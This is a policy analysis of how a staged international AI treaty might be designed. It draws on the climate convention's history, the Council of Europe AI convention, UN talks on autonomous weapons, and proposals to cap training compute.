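Even a country that wanted an emissions limit could find it hard to get one. Belarus was in Annex I but had joined the convention too late to be given a limit at Kyoto. In 2006 the Kyoto parties adopted an amendment to give it one, but too few ratified it for it to enter into force. In 2011 Russia proposed that the COP review the lists periodically. The COP of November 2025 held this proposal "in abeyance", according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its thirtieth session*.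 It did the same with a second review of the industrialised countries' duties, which the convention had required by the end of 1998.

The Paris Agreement bypassed the list without amending it. Every party has to submit a target, and the text still refers to developed and developing countries but doesn't specify which countries belong to each group. It also qualifies the old principle with the words "in the light of different national circumstances", which the United States and China had used in a 2014 joint announcement. The Court concluded from this phrase that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static".

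The parties took 23 years to work around the list, and it still has effects. The Court found the Paris Agreement compatible with the two earlier treaties, rejecting some governments' argument that it had replaced them, so Annex I countries still have their 1992 duties. The division also continues in disputes over money. In 2024 the parties set a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead and any contribution from China or the Gulf states remaining voluntary.

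An AI convention that borrowed the usual division between developed and developing countries would probably put China in the second group, although its AI industry is second only to that of the United States. Naming the leading AI countries would avoid this problem at first, but the list would become outdated once another country caught up. The Montreal Protocol offers a better model, because it gave a developing country extra time to comply only while its use of the listed chemicals stayed below a set amount per person. An AI convention could similarly base a party's duties on whether the computing capacity on its territory exceeds a threshold, though the parties would need an easy way to update that threshold.

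### The missing voting rule

The climate convention instructed the COP to adopt rules of procedure at its first session, in 1995. One option in the draft, rule 42, would have allowed a majority vote when consensus failed. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected, and without a voting rule the parties needed consensus to adopt one. The COP has applied the draft rules without rule 42 ever since. At the 2025 session, the Brazilian presidency proposed making this arrangement automatic and shelving the issue, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025). The parties instead agreed to discuss it again in 2026.

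In practice, consensus has not quite given every state a veto. In 2010 the Mexican president of the COP overruled Bolivia's objection to the Cancún Agreements, and in 2012 the Qatari president overruled a Russian objection in much the same way. Russia responded in 2013 by blocking one of the convention's permanent committees for a whole session, demanding a discussion of how the parties make decisions.

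The convention does let parties adopt amendments to it by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed an amendment that would allow votes on other matters as a last resort. But an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so members of the COP could disagree about whether a vote was valid. The COP has set this proposal aside too.

The latest session, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main political decision. AFP's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) attributes the failure to divisions over fossil fuels and climate science. Chatterjee and Kung's article for the Third World Network, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), blames the EU for insisting on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. It also reports that the parties failed to agree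 on the agenda item about decision-making.

Campaigners quoted by Dawn after the 2025 session called for majority voting because they saw consensus as giving oil producers a veto. It is unclear whether the text would have passed a vote in Antalya. Chatterjee and Kung report that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries, while groups comprising more than 100 developing countries did not support the proposal. The convention has fewer than 200 parties, so at least one of these counts must be wrong.

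Majority voting also has a drawback for AI, because most countries have no frontier AI developers, and if they outvoted the United States and China, either could leave. The leading countries would probably insist on consensus or on a weighted majority like the Montreal Protocol's. Consensus has also held back the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The climate case suggests putting the voting rule in the first treaty, whichever rule is chosen, since any government that gains from consensus can later block a change.

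### A second vote in the US Senate

Making the framework hard to change does not secure domestic support for limits. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. The Senate approved the climate convention in October 1992 without a recorded vote. But its Foreign Relations Committee had obtained an assurance from the Bush administration that any later agreement with binding targets and timetables would be submitted to the Senate. The committee added in its report that the executive could not reinterpret the convention to include such targets without the Senate's consent.

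In July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Under its terms, the United States should not sign a protocol that set new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but it left almost no prospect of 67 votes for a treaty negotiated under the Berlin Mandate. The Senate had approved the Annex I list in 1992, but five years later it objected to how negotiators were using it.

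Each later treaty gives opponents a new opportunity of this kind. A senator risks little by voting for general duties, and companies may not yet know what the limits will cost them. By the time a protocol is ready, companies know the cost, and an election may have changed the government or the legislature. Supporters of limits have to win at both stages, so opponents can block the limits by defeating the protocol alone.

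The second vote can still succeed. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83–0 in 1988 and the Kigali Amendment by 69–27 in 2022, when much of the American chemical industry was in favour. Staging adds a vote, but any design would need the difficult vote on limits.

A treaty can let its parties tighten limits without new ratification votes, as the ozone treaties do. American courts may restrict this method. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as enforceable law in the United States, partly because of constitutional doubts about letting an international body make American law.

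President Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without seeking the Senate's consent. His administration argued that the emissions target was not legally binding and that existing law and the 1992 convention already covered the other duties. American officials had protected this argument in the final hours of the Paris negotiations, when they noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets and had the word changed to "should". Some critics still maintained that the agreement needed the Senate's consent.

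### Leaving and coming back

What one president can join alone, the next can leave alone, and the United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice.

| Date | Status of the United States |
|---|---|
| October 1992 | Ratifies the UNFCCC |
| September 2016 | Joins the Paris Agreement |
| 4 November 2020 | First withdrawal from Paris takes effect |
| 19 February 2021 | Becomes a party to Paris again |
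| 27 January 2025 | Gives notice of its second withdrawal from Paris |
| 27 January 2026 | Second withdrawal takes effect |
| 27 February 2026 | Gives notice of withdrawal from the UNFCCC |
| 27 February 2027 | Withdrawal from the UNFCCC due to take effect |

21st Century Chronicle gives the dates of the first withdrawal and return, and the depositary notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), gives those of the second. The US withdrawal from the convention followed a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 that covered 66 organisations and treaties, according to the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), sets the withdrawal date in February 2027. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

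As of early December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the UNFCCC. It sent no official delegation to COP31 in Antalya, where visiting Democrats promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement (Volcovici (2026), in *US Democrats bring hope of climate comeback to COP31*). A state can revoke its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but in the United States the president makes that decision, and Donald Trump's term lasts until January 2029.

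A party that withdraws from the UNFCCC automatically leaves its protocols and the Paris Agreement as well, while a party that leaves only Paris remains in the UNFCCC. Only parties to the convention can join Paris. In 2021 President Biden could bring the United States back into Paris within 30 days because it was still in the convention. After a withdrawal from the convention, a future president would first have to rejoin it, which takes effect after 90 days.

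Lawyers disagree about whether that president would need the Senate. In *Rejoining Treaties* (2020), the legal scholar Jean Galbraith argues that the Senate's original consent survives a president's withdrawal, so a later president can rely on it. Others argue that ratification used up this consent, so rejoining requires a new vote. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers the withdrawal unlawful, warns that winning two-thirds of the Senate would be nearly impossible now, but believes the next president could rejoin alone. No court appears to have decided the question. Rejoining may not restore confidence, since Resources expects uncertainty about the American commitment to persist for the foreseeable future.

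A party can also get around a protocol's exit rules by leaving the parent treaty. The Paris Agreement did not let parties give notice of withdrawal during its first three years in force, so when President Trump announced the first US withdrawal in June 2017, the United States could not leave before November 2020. Leaving the UNFCCC would have taken only a year and would also have ended US membership of the Paris Agreement. The administration chose the slower route, but another government might choose the faster one. If an AI protocol is meant to bind its parties for several years, the convention above it needs an exit clause at least as strict.

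A strict withdrawal clause might deter countries from joining. Finke expects governments to want a credible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and proposes four months' notice for an agreement that limits training compute. The figure is based on how fast data centres can be built. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the leaders, the fastest construction on record suggests it could have a facility ready in about four months, and members would want to be free to respond. Most of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice. Omitting a withdrawal clause would not necessarily keep states in, since a government that saw no lawful exit might break the agreement.

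### What a court can find in general duties

General duties may require more than governments expected when they accepted them. On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice answered the UN General Assembly's questions about what states must do about climate change and what follows if they fail. The Court's opinion is advisory, so it does not bind governments as a judgment would, but it is the most authoritative reading of the climate treaties so far.

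The Court read the word "shall" in the UNFCCC as creating legal duties, even where the text leaves governments some discretion. It distinguished two types of duty. An obligation of result requires a specific outcome, such as publishing an inventory of emissions. An obligation of conduct requires a state to use all the means at its disposal, and a state that does so complies even if it fails. The Court classed the duty of industrialised countries to adopt climate policies as an obligation of result, and added that the policies must be able to achieve the goal.

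The Court applied similar reasoning to national targets under the Paris Agreement, which provides that each target "will" reflect a party's highest possible ambition. The Court read this as a legal standard, although several governments had argued that it was only an aspiration. Governments must take great care in setting their targets, which together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They must also make their best efforts to meet those targets, including by regulating private companies.

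A state that leaves the climate treaties still has obligations under customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. This law requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in doing so. A state outside the treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has to show that its policies meet these duties. This will apply to the United States after February 2027.

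The same reasoning could give some substance to a framework convention on AI. Suppose the convention required each party to take appropriate measures to prevent serious cross-border harm from AI. A court could conclude that a party must have and enforce laws on frontier developers, assess the risks of especially dangerous projects, and warn other states about them. It could expect more of the United States and China than of countries with less capacity to regulate. A government that didn't regulate its developers at all, or passed a law and never enforced it, would probably be in breach.

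A court could not derive a binding limit from such a duty. The International Court of Justice found no binding quantitative goal in the UNFCCC, and it did not calculate how much any country must cut its emissions under the Paris Agreement. One government could allow ten times as much training compute as another, and both could argue that they had taken appropriate measures.

The Court's climate ruling also relied on scientific assessments that governments had accepted for decades and on the parties' own decisions in favour of 1.5°C. Scientists disagree much more about the risks of AI, and governments have not agreed on what level of risk is too high. A future COP could help by adopting such a level, since the Court confirmed that the parties' decisions can guide how a treaty is interpreted. But the customary duty the Court applied concerns the environment. A court might extend the older rule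 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, but it is uncertain whether a court would apply that rule to training an AI model.

Enforcement would be difficult too. The Court can rule on a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. The General Assembly could request another advisory opinion without their consent, but both countries could ignore it. The 2025 opinion may also make governments more cautious about accepting general duties, since they now know how much a court can infer from them. The Senate committee anticipated this problem in 1992, when it insisted that nobody read binding targets into the convention without the Senate's consent.

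## Has the design already been tried on AI?

Governments have tried both stages of the design on AI, though in different treaties, and neither effort has produced a binding limit. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI, which has not yet entered into force. The parties to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons have spent more than a decade discussing whether to add rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

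### The Council of Europe convention

The drafters planned for stages from the start. Their mandate from the Council of Europe provided for a binding treaty of general principles and allowed further binding or non-binding instruments on particular sectors. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the final text for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the preamble refers to the convention's "framework character".

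The talks were fairly quick. They opened in April 2022, but the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, delayed them until it had its own mandate, because the EU was still working on its AI Act. Serious bargaining lasted only from spring 2023 to March 2024, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the think tank Global Public Policy Institute. The Committee of Ministers, in which every member government has a seat, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

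Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. The convention lists seven principles for these measures, including transparency, privacy, equality and accountability. More concretely, people whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and to complain to an authority. Governments must also have measures for assessing and documenting risks and, where appropriate, testing systems before first use. A country whose laws already do all this can maintain them. EU officials knew during the talks that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the convention.

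The closest thing to a limit is a duty to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The duty covers only uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes the assessment and chooses a milder measure has complied.

### What the convention leaves out

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government can either apply the convention's principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would apply the duties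 to companies through the AI Act.

Governments do not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may be the most important exclusion for frontier AI, because it seems to cover training a new model, however powerful. A ceiling on training compute would therefore probably need an amendment or a separate treaty with a wider scope.

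A dispute between the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks and shaped the rules on companies and national security. The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The United States also wanted the convention to cover national security, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on their security services, but the Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this. Each side blocked the other's broader proposal, so the final text is narrow on both points.

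Campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch opposed both exemptions. Hoxtell reports that technology companies realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them, and that their attendance dropped considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023.

The concession on companies was meant to attract the United States, which signed on the first day. But Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that it will ratify under President Trump. Something similar happened in the biosafety talks, where importers weakened a protocol to accommodate exporters that then stayed out. A change of government probably explains the American position better than bad faith does, but this makes little difference to the countries that made the concession.

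### Ratification and next steps

The convention needs only five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and enters into force three to four months after the fifth. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU counts as one signatory and is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four more ratifications. At least three had to come from the fifteen Council of Europe members that had signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Moldova, Canada and Israel reported in April that they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

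On these figures it cannot enter into force before 2027, more than two and a half years after its adoption. The climate and tobacco conventions entered into force less than two years after adoption, although they needed fifty and forty ratifications. The parties to the ozone convention had adopted the Montreal Protocol within two and a half years of adopting the convention itself.

The convention will have no COP until it enters into force. The parties will then meet to exchange information, recommend how to interpret the text and consider supplementing or amending it. They have twelve months to adopt rules of procedure, and must do so by consensus. The same requirement left the climate COP without a voting rule, although a small group of mostly like-minded countries may find it easier to agree on one.

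Amendments will be hard to pass. The Committee of Ministers has to approve each amendment, and every party has to accept it before it takes effect, so each new party adds a possible veto. Hoxtell writes that the COP could adopt protocols, but the convention has no article on protocols and doesn't give the COP that power. This is not necessarily an obstacle, since the Council of Europe has added protocols to other conventions, including the one on cybercrime, through the Committee of Ministers.

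Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state, but a non-member that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the convention enters into force, and only by invitation with the unanimous consent of the parties. China and India were not at the talks, so both would need such an invitation.

Nobody appears to be drafting a protocol. A steering committee looks after the convention until the COP exists. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) lists eleven tasks for the committee in 2026 and 2027. Seven of them concern HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee adopted two more parts of the method in October 2026, according to the Council of Europe.

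The most likely follow-up is a legal instrument on AI in education. Another committee has to submit a proposal for developing a draft by the end of 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The instrument would apply the convention's existing provisions to one sector. If governments accept the proposal, they will still have to negotiate the text.

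Hoxtell's assessment is mixed. The convention's general, technology-neutral principles should survive changes in AI and give countries without AI laws an easy place to start. National judges could also use them when applying existing human rights law to AI. But the convention creates no new rights, countries will probably implement it unevenly, and the exemptions will weaken it. Villalobos and Maas's warning about conventions without strong obligations seems to apply here, since this one lets each government decide even which uses to prohibit.

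The convention's negotiators were trying to protect human rights, mainly from governments' own use of AI, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt to limit frontier AI. It is more useful as evidence of the political conditions for a first treaty. Governments agreed on general duties within about two years, but only by leaving out or making optional most of what the leading developers and their countries' armed forces do.

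### Protocols on conventional weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a test of the second stage. It has been in force since 1983, its parties meet every year, and they can add a protocol whenever they agree on one. Their attempts to add to the original three protocols have had very different results.

| Weapon | Result inside the convention | Result outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Ban adopted in October 1995 | None |
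| Anti-personnel mines | Restrictions from 1980, tightened in May 1996 | Full ban adopted in September 1997 |
| Cluster munitions | Talks on a protocol failed in November 2011 | Ban adopted in May 2008 |
| Autonomous weapons | No protocol; parties agreed in November 2026 to keep working until 2028 | None so far |

Countries agreed to ban blinding lasers soon after formal talks began. Sweden had raised the idea in the 1980s, an expert group took it up in 1994, and the parties adopted a protocol the following year. They gave up little, because no army depended on these weapons, although China was already marketing one and the United States was developing others. The protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armed forces could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. The United States had resisted a ban until its defence department changed its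 policy a few weeks before the protocol was adopted.

The same conference failed to agree on a ban on landmines, which most armies owned and many used. In May 1996 the parties settled on stricter rules that still allowed anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate one separately, and they adopted it within a year.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, took a similar course. In November 2006 the convention's parties refused to start negotiating a ban, so Norway opened separate talks three months later, which led to a ban in May 2008. The United States and other military powers then backed a weaker protocol inside the convention, which would have prohibited only cluster munitions made before 1980. In 2011 about fifty countries blocked it because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable.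 The consensus rule can therefore also stop a weak agreement from undercutting a stronger one.

The separate treaties were faster and stricter, but neither the mine ban nor the cluster munitions ban binds the United States, Russia or China. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the mine ban.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

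In November 2013 the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, then set up a formal group, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. At a review conference in 2021 they could not agree to start treaty negotiations. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument, but left open what kind of instrument.

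The group made some progress on substance. By September 2025 it had a draft text that would prohibit weapons unable to comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the group that they were ready to negotiate on this basis.

At the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

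Both descriptions are defensible. Elaborating an instrument goes a little further than formulating elements of one, which is all the parties asked for in 2023. But they still have not decided whether the result will be binding, so the work could lead to a protocol, a political declaration or no instrument at all.

If the parties do adopt a protocol in late 2028, it will need twenty ratifications to enter into force. The convention's protocols on blinding lasers and unexploded munitions each took about three years to reach that number. At the same pace, the first binding rules on autonomous weapons would apply from about 2031, some eighteen years after the parties took up the subject.

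### Consensus and the opponents of a binding mandate

The convention has 128 parties, and because they decide by consensus, any one of them can block a mandate. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak outcome in November. ABC News reports that advocacy groups regard Russia as the main obstacle over the years, and that both countries want fewer limits on developing such weapons. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States, even under President Biden, preferred a voluntary declaration on military AI, which it launched in 2023. India has also opposed a binding treaty.

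The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can decide by majority. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The vote suggests that a handful of governments, rather than general indifference, have kept the talks from moving on. It doesn't mean that 166 countries would accept a ban, because the resolution only called for more consultations.

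The case is evidence against the idea that regular meetings lead governments to want limits. Officials and experts have met for more than a decade, and they now understand the technology and one another's positions well enough to draft a text. The remaining obstacle is mostly a conflict of interest, since the countries developing these weapons expect to gain from them. That conflict might ease if the weapons prove disappointing or too dangerous to their owners, but the convention would not have caused either outcome.

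A ban would also require countries to give up more now than it would have earlier. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale, whereas blinding lasers never reached that stage. The closest counterpart in AI to the laser ban may be the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is not a treaty, but the two countries would give up little by making it one, because neither seems to want a machine to make that decision.

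Supporters of binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. But Russia never signed that treaty and the United States never ratified it. Bypassing the opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons is likely to produce a treaty that does not bind them.

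The main military powers are already parties to the existing convention, which is the only clear advantage it offers supporters over a fresh start. Waiting is worthwhile if there is a realistic chance that these powers will accept a protocol. After the November conference, that chance looks small, at least before 2028.

### The UN's civilian talks

The UN has set up new AI bodies without a treaty. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence every year, without prescribing policies. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and other participants, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

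Governments thus have the shared assessments and regular meetings of a framework convention without accepting any legal duties. But like the empty institutions Dimitrov studied, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion with no authority to negotiate rules.

Such bodies can still lead to a treaty. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and after its first report in 1990 the General Assembly opened the negotiations that produced the climate convention. The scientific panel on AI could play a similar part if it reached clear conclusions about dangerous systems. That would fill a gap, because the Council of Europe convention excludes most research and development, the weapons convention covers only weapons, and no treaty body currently has the task of negotiating limits on how companies train frontier models.

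Support for the UN's role is already divided. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In November its Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia introduced the draft, which would affirm the UN's role in convening discussions on non-military uses of AI in development and also addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue.

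The vote did not measure support for regulating AI, because the draft contained no limits and many of the objections were about procedure. The United States argued that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

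Cuba supported the draft and argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but asked other governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

Governments' positions on the draft complicate any attempt to negotiate a global convention at the UN. Russia, which has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, sponsored the draft, and the EU, the only party so far to have ratified the Council of Europe's treaty, objected to it. Governments evidently disagree about who should lead the discussion as well as what the rules should be, and a treaty proposal would have to overcome both disagreements.

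Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks to be set up within a year. Such a framework need not be a treaty. If governments want a treaty, a year would be very short, since the Council of Europe took about two years to agree on general duties among a much smaller group. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. Guterres had also wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the conference in Geneva had just put off that decision for another two years.

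## What would a staged AI treaty contain, and who wants limits first?

Researchers have drafted several treaties to fill this gap. Some begin with a framework convention and leave the limits to a protocol, while others cap training compute in the first text. The two approaches are more similar than they look, because every draft postpones something important, though they differ in what they postpone.

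### A convention with nine possible protocols

The most detailed staged proposal is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The convention's objective would be "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity. Its principles would commit governments to do enough together to meet that objective, infringe on sovereignty as little as possible, and prepare for worst-case scenarios. The convention would have to create only one institution, a COP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving other bodies to the protocols so that governments can agree on the convention quickly.

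They list nine possible protocols. Three would spread the benefits of AI by widening access to AI tools, using AI to produce global public goods such as vaccines, and sharing the income it generates. Four would address military uses, mass persuasion by AI, concentrations of power, and risks to public safety. The remaining two would set up a legitimate way to make decisions about future AI and a worldwide discussion of human-level or sentient systems. The list is illustrative, and some topics may suit separate treaties better.

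The protocols on benefits could attract countries without an AI industry. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue that commitments to share very large gains are easier to obtain before anyone has made those gains. But the parties to the biodiversity convention adopted protocols on trade and benefit-sharing, and none on the main causes of biodiversity loss. An AI convention could similarly lead to a protocol on access to AI tools long before one that restricts the leading developers.

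To avoid this, the proposal gives priority to a protocol on public safety, on the grounds that a catastrophe could kill millions or even billions of people, that it might be possible within a few years, and that all countries have an interest in preventing it. The proposal calls for governments to adopt the convention and this protocol as soon as possible. A core group of states could start the protocol without waiting for a reluctant government, and it should eventually apply everywhere. However, a core group without the United States or China would have little AI development to limit.

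### Four tiers of risk

The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers, according to the risk they pose to public safety worldwide.

| Tier | Assessed risk | What the protocol would permit |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone may develop and use the system, subject to national law |
| Two | Manageable | Only licensed developers and users may do so, under common international standards |
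| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety and control methods are good enough |

To get a licence for a tier-two system, a developer might have to pass an outside safety evaluation and show that it can protect the model from theft. The joint laboratory would have a monopoly on tier three because companies and countries racing each other may cut corners on safety.

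A political council would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would assess how much risk each type of system poses. An agency would set licensing standards and monitor compliance, and a separate body would settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare the risk limit to those in nuclear power, where a plant's chance of severe core damage typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the council set the same limit for a global catastrophe, scientists' estimates for a planned model might range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The proposal advises regulators to rely on the most cautious estimates, so they would use the 1 in 1,000 figure and the council would prohibit the model.

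The tiers would become binding limits only after the council had set the thresholds and the commission had assigned systems to tiers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest no figures for AI and no voting rule for the council, and they acknowledge that methods for assessing these risks are at an early stage. A government could therefore ratify both the convention and the protocol without knowing whether its companies' next models would be legal. This would make the protocol easier to accept, but governments would still have to agree later, in the council, on the hardest question, which is where to set the thresholds.

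The same protocol could work in very different circumstances. If AI advanced slowly and control methods improved, most systems would stay in the first two tiers, and national regulators would handle most of the oversight. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could.

### One convention for rival blocs

Villalobos and Maas favor a framework convention for a different reason. They are concerned that international rules on AI are fragmented. The OECD and UNESCO have issued recommendations, the G7 has a code of conduct, and governments have signed declarations at AI summits and passed resolutions at the UN. Most of these texts are non-binding, and critics consider the smaller groups too weak or too exclusive. A separate treaty for each AI issue could worsen the fragmentation, since rival blocs could join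 different treaties and develop incompatible rules. Under a single convention, the United States and China would at least belong to the same COP, even if they ratified different protocols.

However, both blocs may accept a convention only because it requires so little. Villalobos and Maas therefore settle on a hybrid convention, with a wide scope and specific obligations on issues where states already converge. Those obligations would apply while governments negotiated protocols, a process that has usually taken years.

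How much such a convention could limit at first depends on where states already agree. Cass-Beggs and colleagues see signs that the United States and China both want to keep autonomous weapons under human oversight and out of nuclear systems. Both countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that AI poses significant risks. But this is far from agreement on a ceiling for training compute. A hybrid convention based only on what governments already accept would probably start with AI in nuclear weapons and leave limits on frontier training for later.

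Some Chinese institutions also favour a gradual approach. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) was written by a group with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge and mostly Chinese contributors. It proposes a UN platform that could "gradually" establish duties for states through international conventions, and cites the climate convention as a model. Like the climate treaties, it would give countries different responsibilities, but it would base them partly on technological capacity, on which China should rank near the top. It recommends joint procedures for suspending risky experiments in an emergency, but does not recommend a permanent ceiling on training.

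### Treaties that start with a ceiling

Supporters of limits-first treaties doubt that governments have time for a gradual approach. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, argue that AI companies know their systems could be highly dangerous but keep racing each other, and that only regulation can stop them. Under the draft treaty, states would regulate systems trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP and prohibit those trained with more than 10²⁴. They would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how little compute was needed.

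The prohibition covers developing, possessing and using both military and civilian systems. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months before the proposal, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Parties would therefore have had to withdraw a product that millions of people were already using.

The treaty would enter into force sixty days after any two countries had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. Parties would report their own large concentrations of AI chips and promise to negotiate an agency to verify compliance, but independent inspections would have to wait for a further protocol. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, which Miotti and Wasil expect to fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build dangerous systems. Their draft is almost a framework convention in reverse, since it sets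 the limit in the first treaty and leaves the main institution to be negotiated later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) gives verification a much larger role. It also prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance. The United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body, which would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement's purpose also explains its urgency, because if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a protocol adopted after someone had built it would come too late.

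They call their thresholds best guesses that need further study, and say that such details might not go into the agreement itself. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also expect governments to spread the measures over several agreements. Both steps would make the main text easier to negotiate, but a threshold left out of that text would not be binding until governments agreed on it elsewhere.

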